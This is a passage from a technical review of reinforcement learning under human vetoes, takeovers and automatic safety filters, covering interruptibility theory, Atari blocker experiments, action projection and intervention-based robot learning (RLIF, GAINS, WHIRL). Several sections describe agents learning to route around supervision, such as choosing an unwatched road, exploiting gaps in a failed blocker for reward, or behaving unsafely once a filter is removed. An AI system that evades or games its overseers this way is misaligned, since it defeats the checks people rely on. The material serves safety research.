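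| Empirical Sarsa | 10 | 0 | Road 2, earns 5 | Road 2, earns 3 |
| Q-learning, proposed action recorded | 0 | 4 | Road 2, earns 5 | Road 1 and "slow", earns 4 |

### Actions that never run

The 10 in this example is only the robot's estimate of the value of "fast". The true value might be 10, or it might be −100 because the action ends in a crash. Q-learning would correct the estimate if the robot could sometimes execute "fast", but an absolute veto prevents this. The guarantee therefore no longer holds, because it requires the robot to execute every action infinitely often. In B, the robot keeps its initial guess and does not learn the best policy for a world without a supervisor.

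Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by letting the robot ignore some interruptions. When the human presses the button, the robot obeys with a probability that rises towards 1 during training. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, the share of ignored interruptions after t steps is c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, or 28 hours of operation at ten steps a second. Reaching 1% would take about 10⁴³ steps. A smaller constant lowers the share but never brings it to zero. El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster schedule may be enough in practice.

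This is acceptable for actions that are merely inefficient. But the theorem also requires the robot to execute catastrophic actions, which the supervisor is there to prevent. Human supervisors do miss things, so a real robot may sometimes execute an action that is normally vetoed, and the estimate then improves because of the accident that the veto was supposed to prevent.

Training a neural network on some actions also changes its value estimates for similar actions the robot has never tried. These estimates are extrapolations, and the network may be extrapolating from actions the supervisor allows to actions the supervisor blocks. Q-learning also takes the maximum over all the estimates for a state, so a single vetoed action with an inflated value can raise the estimated value of every sequence of actions that leads to it.

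One remedy is to leave vetoed actions out of the maximum. Krasowski and colleagues describe this for Q-learning with neural networks, where the maximum covers only next actions that a checker has verified as safe. In the road example, the best permitted action in B is "slow", so road 1 is then worth 4. Each update to the estimate for road 1 requires information about which actions would be vetoed in B. A person cannot provide this thousands of times a second, but a stored table of vetoes or a trained blocker could.

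### Recording the proposed or the executed action

Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record a replaced action. The designer can store the proposed action with the actual outcome, the proposed action with the actual outcome and a penalty, the executed action with its own reward, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action as separate records. Krasowski and colleagues expect proposed actions to suit on-policy algorithms, which assume that the data come from the current policy. Executed actions may suit off-policy algorithms better. The lava gridworld of Abel and colleagues stores the proposed action with a penalty, and later simulator experiments compare several of the four methods.

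Algorithms differ in which action they learn from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates values, learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. Recovery RL instead treats the proposed action as if the robot had executed it. *RECREG* (2026) notes that this makes the interventions part of the environment. In B, for example, "fast" is then simply a command that makes the robot stop. Both choices are coherent, but they pose different learning problems.

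Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe the result of this approach as an unsafe policy acting in a safeguarded environment. They study automatic filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and identify a problem they call action aliasing, in which many different unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and therefore the same reward. The learner gets no sign that one proposal was almost acceptable and another far off. A human's fixed fallback makes this problem more extreme, since every vetoed proposal ends in the same stop.

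The usual remedy for aliasing is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues report that earlier studies, including one with real quadrotors, found this more effective than a constant penalty or no penalty. An override lets the designer measure this distance by comparing the two actions, but a bare veto does not.

Recording proposals also makes the estimates depend on how attentive the supervisor is. Suppose "fast" earns 10 when the robot carries it out, and the supervisor misses a share p of the attempts. Its estimate then settles at 10p. Once the supervisor misses more than half of the attempts, the estimate exceeds 5 and the robot returns to road 1. With a penalty of 200 for each blocked attempt, the robot returns only when the supervisor misses more than about 97.6% of them.

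Takeovers can bias learning in the other direction. Suppose a robot gets stuck, the human steers it to success, and the algorithm passes some of the reward back to the steps before the takeover. The algorithm then overvalues those steps, because the policy could not have finished the job from there. A robot trained this way might learn to seek interventions. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes TORL-VLA, a system tested on real robots. Its critic does not credit the policy's earlier actions with success that follows an intervention.

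### Policies with memory, and robots that learn side by side

The theorems assume that the robot observes the full state at every step. Many robots do not, and some use policies with a memory that summarises what they have seen. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action MDP to this case. It simulates a drone that flies to a destination through air traffic, with patchy information about the other aircraft's positions. A supervisor occasionally takes over the steering for a limited number of steps.

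The algorithm does not update the policy on proposed actions that did not run, but it still uses the interrupted steps to train the critic and the memory. Because the critic learns from what actually happened, the policy can learn to account for future interruptions, much as in Empirical Sarsa. However, the simulation scheduled interruptions at random during training, so the drone could not learn to avoid triggering them.

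Even so, the risk of collision rose after an interruption ended. During a takeover, the policy's memory keeps updating on a flight path that the policy did not choose, and afterwards the memory held less usable information about the task. The researchers then gave the policy two more inputs: its own last proposal and a flag showing whether someone had replaced that proposal. The best of their three designs had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than a standard policy trained with the same interruptions. An algorithm that does not penalize the policy for replaced actions can therefore still produce a policy that flies badly when it regains control.

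A second assumption is that only one agent is learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car, Adam, sometimes brakes by hand, but not when the car behind is very close, because he fears a collision. The rear car loses time whenever Adam brakes, so it learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops braking. The rear car learns this from interruptions to the front car, even though it is never interrupted itself.

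Q-learning does not fix this if each car learns only the values of its own actions, because each car's environment includes the other car, whose behaviour changes when it is interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that discarding the affected observations restores the guarantee if the cars can detect each other's interruptions.

### Ignoring vetoes or learning from them

If a designer chooses an algorithm that ignores vetoes, such as Q-learning that records executed actions, the policy has no incentive to evade the supervisor. In the road example, suppose a third road leads from A, with a reward of −1, to an unsupervised copy of B. "Fast" runs there and gives a reward of 10, so the third road is worth 9. Q-learning with executed actions still values road 1 at 10, so it prefers road 1 to the detour. Empirical Sarsa values road 1 at 0 and Q-learning with proposed actions values it at 4,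 so both take the unsupervised road.

A larger penalty for blocked proposals does not change this. Q-learning values B by its best action, which is "slow", so road 1 is worth 4 whether the penalty for a blocked "fast" is 0 or 200. The robot learns from the penalty only not to propose "fast" in front of the supervisor. To make the third road unattractive, the reward would have to penalize the harm itself, whether or not the supervisor is watching.

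Langlois and Everitt see another advantage in algorithms that ignore oversight. Such a policy keeps proposing whatever its reward favours, so the supervisor can easily see a fault in the reward. They consider this arguably preferable, even though the policy gets less reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same decision process in terms of cause and effect, also says that ignoring possible changes to its decisions is generally suboptimal for an agent.

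The supervisor can never stop watching, because the policy keeps proposing the vetoed action, as it did in the Pong experiments of Saunders and colleagues. A person gets tired, but an automatic shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues can check every action for as long as the robot runs.

Most people who train robots want a policy that learns from vetoes and so needs fewer of them. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) makes avoiding interventions the explicit aim. Its analysis shows that a stop signal alone narrows the set of acceptable policies without selecting one. In the road example, a policy can avoid vetoes by taking road 2, by driving slowly through B, or by taking the road that nobody watches. The proposed method therefore combines the stop signals with an existing policy that already behaves reasonably.

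The incentive to avoid the supervisor matters more for robots that can influence when and where people watch them, so the case for having the learning algorithm ignore vetoes is stronger for these robots. An arm bolted to a bench beside its supervisor can reduce its vetoes mostly by moving more carefully. The warehouse robot can reduce them by staying indoors, and a mobile robot may be able to work where the supervisor cannot see it.

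## Experiments in games and simulators with a blocked agent

A catastrophe in a video game does no real harm, so researchers can let one agent run unsupervised and count the catastrophes a supervisor would have prevented. Saunders and colleagues did this in 2017, in the experiment that started research on human vetoes during learning.

### Three Atari games

A player's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose one outcome in each of three games to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, it was moving the paddle into a strip at the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the barriers that protect the player. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, which the bird avoids mostly by staying away from the coyote that chases it.

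For the first 4.5 hours, a new agent played a slowed-down version of the game while a human watched every frame and blocked catastrophic moves. Two of the researchers took this role. The researchers then paused the game and trained a blocker on the recorded vetoes. The blocker took over from the human, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The agents in Pong and Road Runner used A3C, a policy-gradient method, and the agent in Space Invaders used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network.

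Each game handled blocked moves differently. In Pong, the system always replaced a blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, it removed "fire" from the agent's command and executed the rest, so the ship still moved in the direction the agent chose. In Road Runner, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again. To avoid blocking every option, the system always allowed the action that the blocker rated least likely to be catastrophic.

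The researchers compared the blocked agents with two others. One had no oversight. The other began under the same human supervision and afterwards received a penalty for every catastrophic action, but nothing blocked the action. The comparison with this second agent tests whether a penalty is enough without a veto. The test was weaker in Space Invaders, where the software reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points an agent might earn later.

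### The blocker and its threshold

The blocker was a small convolutional neural network, a type commonly used to classify images. It took the game screen and the proposed action as input and produced a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the action was to be catastrophic. The system blocked every action that scored above a chosen threshold.

The threshold determines which mistakes the blocker makes. Suppose a harmless move scores 0.15 and a catastrophic one scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.1 blocks both moves, and one of 0.5 allows both. Missing a catastrophe was much worse than blocking a harmless move, so Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game.

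### Results

The agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The blocked agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Agents that were penalised but not blocked caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the games. They also learned more slowly than the blocked agents and ended with much lower scores. Blocking changes how the game responds to the agent's moves, which could have made learning harder, but Saunders and colleagues saw no sign of this.

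The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers tried it on agents it had not been trained with. These were A3C agents with different networks, Double DQN, and an agent that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. All of these agents could still master the game. A supervisor's work can therefore protect several agents, at least when the hazard is as simple as a paddle's height on the screen.

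### Forgetting in Pong

The trained Pong agent still proposed a forbidden move about once in a hundred episodes. This may have been chance, since A3C draws its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and will occasionally pick even a very unlikely move. Continued training may also have been erasing what the agent had learned about the strip.

Saunders and colleagues separated these explanations by switching off each factor. They removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and stopped the learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

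| How the agent picks an action | Learning rate | Forbidden moves proposed per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while learning continued made the agent worse, but freezing the network cut the rate by three quarters. The main cause was therefore catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. Once the agent avoids the strip, its new experience no longer contains the penalty. A3C has no replay buffer to bring back old examples, and updates made for other reasons can also change the probability of the forbidden move. In the trained agent, this probability kept varying between one in a billion and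 three in ten. When it rises that high, the agent soon tries the move, receives the penalty and learns again to avoid the move.

Unlike Q-learning that records executed actions, the Pong agent learned from its vetoes, but it later forgot what it had learned. The agent without a blocker goes through the same cycle of learning and forgetting, but it has to cause a real catastrophe each time to be reminded.

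The blocker therefore had to stay in place for as long as the agent was learning. The last row of the table suggests that engineers might be able to remove it if they freeze the policy before use. However, they would have to freeze the policy when the forbidden move had a low probability, and a zero rate in Pong is weak evidence of how a robot would behave in situations absent from its training.

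### Road Runner and the failed blocker

The first Road Runner blocker seemed to work, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of the agent with no oversight.

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can collect more points than on the harder second level. The blocker recognised the usual ways of dying, but the policy eventually drifted into situations unlike those in the blocker's training data. The blocker failed to stop some deaths there, the agent earned points from them, and ordinary reinforcement learning trained it to return. The agent needed only random exploration and a reward to find this gap, not a representation of the blocker.

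The researchers had tested the blocker on human-labelled examples kept out of its training. But those examples came from the same early period of play, so a good result showed only that the blocker could handle an agent that behaved like a beginner. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further periods of supervision as the agent's behaviour changes.

The researchers used a simpler fix. They looked through the 20,000 frames in the training set, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a few labelling mistakes had evidently caused many of the deaths. The researchers found these mistakes only because the blocker had already failed, at a rate of about 2,000 deaths per million frames.

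### The cost of the human's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a blocker by multiplying three quantities:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, and the agent attempted one catastrophe per 166 observations. The human therefore labelled nearly 20,000 observations, which took about 4.4 hours at 0.8 seconds each.

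The total was this low because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the strip and attempted only about one catastrophe per 100,000 observations. If the supervisor had started with an agent that already attempted catastrophes this rarely, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

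Training the blocker thus takes more human time when the learner is safer. This is a problem for robotics, where engineers try to make a robot fairly safe in a simulator before it moves in the real world. Such a robot makes few mistakes for its supervisor to label, but it may still make a serious one.

The vetoes themselves can cause this problem. In Space Invaders, the ship starts on the left of the screen. After the human had blocked its shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that the human would have needed 70 hours to collect examples under those two barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes with the ship in the centre or on the right.

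When hazards are rare, human oversight can take too long to be practical. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, a supervisor might want to stop the player from walking off ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the agents of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge. Watching every frame at 0.8 seconds each would take about two and a half years. Faster labelling would help, but the researchers assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation. At that speed, the 110 days in the Pong example would shrink to two weeks of continuous work.

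They propose reducing the other two quantities. A blocker that learns from fewer examples would need to see fewer catastrophes, and an agent that explores aggressively at first, while the human is watching, would provide those examples sooner. The human could also rest while the agent is far from danger, but the program that calls them back must never miss a new hazard. Later systems use automatic reviewers for some of this monitoring.

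### Vetoes issued by a program

Abel and colleagues avoided the labour problem by having a program do the blocking. Their game, Catcher, is a simplified Pong in which the agent receives numbers describing the state instead of an image. They added a speed limit for the paddle and a large negative reward for exceeding it. The program checked every proposed action and blocked those that would break the limit.

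Over 16 trials, the blocked agent did much better from the start. The unblocked agent gradually learned to keep its speed down and had almost caught up after 400,000 actions, but by then its total return over training was about five times worse.

A second experiment vetoed actions that were only wasteful. An agent drove a taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, and whenever it tried to drop a passenger anywhere except the destination, the program cancelled the action and gave a reward of −0.01. Both learning algorithms that Abel and colleagues tested learned faster with these vetoes. One of them, R-MAX, which builds a model of its surroundings, solved the task in a few episodes. An early drop-off was never useful, so each veto only narrowed the agent's search.

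### Replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions

When a program acts as the supervisor, researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times. Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of automatic check on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. Replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. They tested each check with five learning algorithms and ten training runs per algorithm.

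All three checks prevented every safety violation, while the unprotected agents still committed some after their learning had levelled off. On average, replacement earned the most reward on the drone task and changed fewer actions than projection.

This ranking partly reflects how the researchers built the checks. Projection moves the robot to the edge of what is safe, where few safe next actions may remain and small numerical errors can prevent the program from finding one. Masking could represent only box-shaped sets of safe actions, and it did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the drone. The main version of replacement picked a random safe action, which requires knowing the whole set of safe actions. A human supervisor is more likely to use a fixed fallback, which Krasowski and colleagues found was also among the best methods when combined with a penalty.

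They also compared the four ways of recording a replaced action. The results below are averages over the five algorithms on the drone task.

| What the learning algorithm recorded | When the check replaced actions | When the check projected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Good | Much worse than with replacement |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Best, with the fewest interventions | Best, with the fewest interventions |
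| Executed action | Worse than recording the proposal | Better than recording the proposal |
| Penalised proposal and executed action | Worse than recording the proposal | Better than recording the proposal |

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that recording the executed action hurts under replacement because a replacement tends to differ more from what the policy would have chosen. This matters most for on-policy algorithms such as PPO. On the pendulum, continuous PPO learned so badly from projected actions that the check still changed 76% of its actions after training. With a penalty on the proposed action, the check changed none. TD3, an off-policy algorithm, needed no corrections there under either rule.

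Markgraf and colleagues followed this up in 2025 and found that whether a penalty helps depends on the task. With A2C, an on-policy method, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction greatly improved the results on a pendulum and a drone. The best position in both tasks lies well inside the safe region, so pushing the robot away from the edge also helps it perform the task. In a navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles, the same kind of penalty slightly reduced performance. Even on the pendulum, too large a penalty could do significant harm.

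Markgraf and colleagues also tested building the projection into the policy, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how a small change to the proposed action would change the executed one. With further improvements, this approach matched or beat the penalty method for TD3, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. A robot with a human supervisor cannot use the technique directly because nobody has a formula for how the person's correction depends on the proposal.

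### Training with a check and then removing it

A policy that trains under a check may come to depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. Following the path exactly would have taken the drone slightly outside its position limits. An automatic filter used a model of the drone to predict its motion 20 steps ahead and changed unsafe commands as little as possible.

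The researchers penalised each correction by a weight times its squared size, then tested the trained policies with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
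| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1, the policies flew well only while the filter corrected them. With a larger penalty, they earned the same return with or without the filter. Every policy still broke the safety limits without the filter, though less often with larger penalties.

During training, agents without a filter or penalty broke a limit on 82.8% of steps, compared with about 0.2% for filtered agents. The filtered agents' few violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Of these same policies, the drone policy with the best supervised score was among the worst without supervision, so a developer should not judge a robot's safety by how it performs with its supervisor present.

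This dependence need not reduce performance if the check stays on permanently. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would take the robot to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety. An algorithm that finds the best policy in an ordinary environment will also find the best safe policy behind such a filter. In simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, their filtered agents committed no violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered agents. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps its filter unchanged between training and use, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

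The proof assumes that the filter never changes and never blocks a safe action, and a human supervisor cannot guarantee either. Automatic checks cannot guarantee both without an accurate model. *RECREG* guarantees safety from the first training step only in the version that is given the exact probability of every outcome. Its other versions have to estimate the danger from experience.

### What a simulated catastrophe leaves out

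The repaired blocker for the Atari game Road Runner let through one death per 10,000 frames. At the same rate, a robot arm that makes ten decisions a second would cause a catastrophe about every 17 minutes. Saunders and colleagues could let the first blocker fail, study the recordings and start again, but a robot may injure someone the first time its blocker misses a dangerous action.

Researchers can put a simulated agent wherever they need it. In Space Invaders, the supervisors got their missing examples by moving the ship to the other barriers. To collect examples of a robot about to hit a person, someone would have to arrange the near-collision. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also started their filtered training episodes only from states that the filter had confirmed as safe, but a robot in a home or factory may be switched on in a state that nobody has checked.

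The Atari supervisors could see the entire game on one screen and were watching for a single kind of harm, which they had defined themselves. A robot's cameras may miss a person standing behind it, and its supervisor cannot list every kind of accident in advance. Automatic checks have a similar weakness because their guarantees, as Krasowski and colleagues point out, hold only if the sensors report the robot's state to within a known margin of error.

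The model behind a check may also be less accurate on a real machine. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues moved from their first simulation to a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, they used a simpler model of its motion. The largest error in predicting a single step rose from 0.0205 to 0.1267. Because many of the errors were outliers, the team designed the filter for errors of up to 0.0515, which was smaller than some they had already measured.

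They trained the policies for these flights in simulation, then flew each one five times on the real drone. Training with the filter raised the return by up to 20% over training with neither a filter nor a penalty, but by at most 1.5% over training with only an ordinary penalty for breaking the limits.

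## Trials that treat an intervention as a sign of a mistake

The Atari agents had a game score to maximise, with an added penalty for a veto. Many robot tasks have no such score. It is hard, for example, to write a program that measures how well a robot has unfolded a cloth. But a supervisor who takes over has judged that the robot was doing something wrong, and several research groups have trained robots on that judgement, sometimes with no other reward.

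### Learning from disengagements

Developers of self-driving cars call a takeover by the safety driver a disengagement, and they measure progress by the distance between disengagements. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, turned this measure into a reward. They trained a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre private road. The reward was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the car received more reward the further it drove by itself. After 11 episodes and 15 minutes of training, it drove the whole road without an intervention. A car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions on the same road.

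The safety driver sometimes took over for reasons other than a mistake by the car, such as another driver wanting to use the road, so the system had an "undo" command that discarded the episode and restored the earlier policy. Kendall and colleagues foresaw that their reward might lead the car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, and that the training signal would weaken as the car improved and the driver intervened less.

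Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, trained a model to predict disengagements, the moments when a person takes over from the robot. Their wheeled robot drove along pavements, followed by a person with a remote control who took over when it hit an obstacle or strayed into the street or a driveway. From a camera image and a sequence of possible steering commands, the model estimated the probability of a disengagement at each step. The robot compared thousands of sequences, executed the first command of the one with the lowest predicted risk of disengagement, and planned again. On 2.3 kilometres of unfamiliar pavement, it averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a policy trained by imitation.

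Kahn and colleagues also trained a policy by estimating Q-values from the same recordings, with a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. It averaged only 2 metres. The reward may not have caused this poor result, because the policy learned from a fixed set of recordings and the algorithm was their own reconstruction of Kendall's method. Three years later, a different algorithm succeeded with almost the same reward.

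### How RLIF works

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that people can often detect a mistake more easily than they can correct it. For example, a safety driver might slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting into that position.

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, works as follows:

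1. The robot follows its current policy while a supervisor watches.
2. The supervisor may take over for a few steps and then hand back control, as often as necessary.
3. The system gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to every other step. There is no reward for completing the task.
4. It stores all the steps, the supervisor's as well as the robot's, and trains the policy on them with an off-policy algorithm. Then the robot tries again.

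The penalty applies to one step, but it also lowers the Q-values of the earlier actions that led there. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, an action that made the intervention inevitable ten steps later has a value of −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.9. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the actions that lead to a mistake as well as the mistake itself. It doesn't have to copy the supervisor's actions, although these stay in the data as examples of what such actions lead to.

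### A supervisor who judges well but acts poorly

To test this in simulation, Luo and colleagues used an artificial supervisor. It has a policy for acting and a separate set of Q-values for judging actions, which come from a reference policy that may be much better than the acting policy. In each state, the supervisor uses these Q-values to compare the robot's proposed action with the one it would take itself. If its own action is better by more than a margin δ, it intervenes with probability β. Otherwise it intervenes with probability 1 − β.

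In these trials, β is typically 0.95, so the supervisor overlooks one bad action in 20 and interrupts one acceptable action in 20. Even a perfect policy would receive some penalties, but the robot can still learn because bad actions are penalized far more often.

The theorem bounds how far the learned policy's return, V, falls short of the best possible return, V*. Let V_ref be the return of the reference policy and V_sup the return of the supervisor's own policy. Then

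V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_sup) + δε/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the larger of the two rates at which the learned policy chooses a different action from each of these two policies. When the policy is learned by imitating the supervisor, the corresponding bound is V* − V_sup + δε/(1 − γ).

For example, suppose the best return is 100, the reference policy earns 95 and the supervisor earns 10. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 5. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 10, while the bound for imitation is 95. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, so imitation's actual shortfall may be smaller than 95.

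The proof requires β above one half. An acceptable action then has a higher expected reward than an unacceptable one, and the best policy under the intervention reward takes acceptable actions in every state. Each of these actions is at most δ worse than the reference policy's choice, and the discounted losses add up as they did for vetoes.

The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best policy for the intervention reward, and that the supervisor's policy and the reference policy both meet the supervisor's standard. The most important assumption is that the supervisor applies this standard in every state, which a supervisor who watches only for collisions does not do. The theorem also does not exactly describe the simulated supervisor. In the proof, the supervisor intervenes if the robot's action falls short of either the reference policy's choice or the supervisor's own, whereas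 the simulated supervisor compares the action only with its own choice.

### Results in simulation

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: a robot hand turning a pen to a target orientation, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They varied the supervisor's skill and compared RLIF with HG-DAgger, which trains the policy to imitate the human's corrections. They also tested RLIF with interventions at random moments. A score of 100 represents expert performance.

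| Task and supervisor's skill | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | Imitating corrections | Imitating demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 54.1 |
| Pen, 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 54.1 |
| Walker, 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 44.5 |
| Walker, 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 44.5 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 64.8 |

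With the 10% supervisor on the pen task, RLIF scored more than twice as high as imitation of the corrections, partly because the poor corrections had made the imitator worse. Imitating the original demonstrations without any corrections scored 54.1 (last column). RLIF beat that by only about 10 points, and its score varied by ±17.6. Its advantage over the demonstrations was much larger and more consistent on the walker and hopper.

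Random interventions did much worse than well-timed ones on the pen task and on the walker task with the weak supervisor, so the timing of interventions clearly mattered. With the strong walker supervisor, random interventions did almost as well, perhaps because the data contained many good actions to learn from. In that setting, one version of imitation learning with frequent random interventions beat RLIF, scoring 112.7.

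In a further test on the walker, Luo and colleagues made the supervisor's judgement worse. A supervisor with 20% skill and excellent judgement had produced a score of 102.9. The score fell to 33.6 when the Q-values behind the judgement were trained on a 10% expert's data. A supervisor with 110% skill and the same poor judgement produced 78.9, with large variation. RLIF therefore requires less skill from the supervisor but depends heavily on their judgement.

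### Results on a robot arm

Luo and colleagues then trained a real arm, with a human supervisor, to insert a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and, in a separate task, to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. The policy acted on camera images ten times a second, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations. The supervisor took over by touching a 3D mouse whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly.

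The peg policy succeeded in all 20 test attempts after 20 minutes of training, including resets and computation. The cloth policy succeeded in 19 of its 20 attempts after seven rounds of practice. These results are strong for robots trained without a task reward, but the tests were small. A policy with a true success rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

### Where to put the blame

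RLIF penalises the step just before the takeover, but people's reaction times vary, so the penalty can fall on a harmless action. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second, which is at least three steps for an arm running at ten hertz. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

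The GAINS system keeps RLIF's penalty of −1 and adds a reward of 10 for success. It estimates a range of possible returns for each action, not only the average. The robot samples several actions and chooses the one with the highest average over the lower part of that range. An action that sometimes leads to a takeover therefore scores lower than one with the same average return but less variation.

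In a simulated box-arranging task, removing this cautious choice lowered the success rate by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly on the USB task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operator intervened late or inaccurately because the parts were partly hidden and the task needed great precision.

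*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) spreads the penalty for a takeover over the three steps before it, subtracting 0.05 from the reward for the last step, 0.03 from the second-to-last and 0.018 from the third-to-last. The system learns small corrections to a policy that already imitates demonstrations. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the total penalty cannot exceed about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success.

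On an easy peg task, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. This is a large effect for such small penalties. With a discount factor of 0.97, succeeding one step later lowers the discounted reward by 0.3, more than all the penalties in an episode combined. The robot therefore has little reason to sacrifice success to avoid a takeover. But Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the penalties' contribution only on this task, their easiest, and training the policy to copy the human's actions mattered more, since success reached only 20% without it.

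At the start of a takeover, the operator is still adjusting to the robot, and the learner can mistake this adjustment for part of the recovery. *ROVE* (2026) therefore places the penalty after the adjustment. Success at wiping a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50% when the penalty was moved to the start of the takeover.

### Predicting the next takeover

WHIRL, the pedal system in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, uses takeovers to train a predictor. The system controls an arm and a hand with 16 joints. The supervisor presses a foot pedal to take over, then moves the arm with a 3D mouse and the hand with a sensor glove. At takeover, the hand starts from its current pose and follows only the glove's later movements, which prevents a sudden jump.

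One operator supervised all the training and could press the pedal only if the hand was about to leave its permitted workspace, or if it was losing or had just dropped an object that it could still grasp. The operator had to release the pedal as soon as the problem was over, and could not use it to improve the robot's posture or demonstrate a better movement.

The system starts with a policy that imitates 15 to 30 demonstrations. This policy stays fixed, and a second policy learns corrections to it by reinforcement learning. A separate neural network, the world model, takes the current state and action and learns to predict the next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and whether the human will be in control at the next step.

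The takeover prediction then steers the policy. Training moves the policy towards actions that score well on

predicted reward − probability of ending − 0.4 × probability of takeover − uncertainty

as well as towards actions with high Q-values. If an action raises the probability of a takeover from 10% to 60%, its score falls by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Success has a reward of 10, so this is about as bad as losing a 2% chance of immediate success. The takeover prediction does not enter the targets that train the Q-values.

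The researchers compared four policies on five real tasks. Each policy added something to the one before. During these tests, the supervisor could stop the robot in an emergency but could not correct it.

| Task | Imitation only | With trial and error | With takeovers added | With the world model added (WHIRL) |
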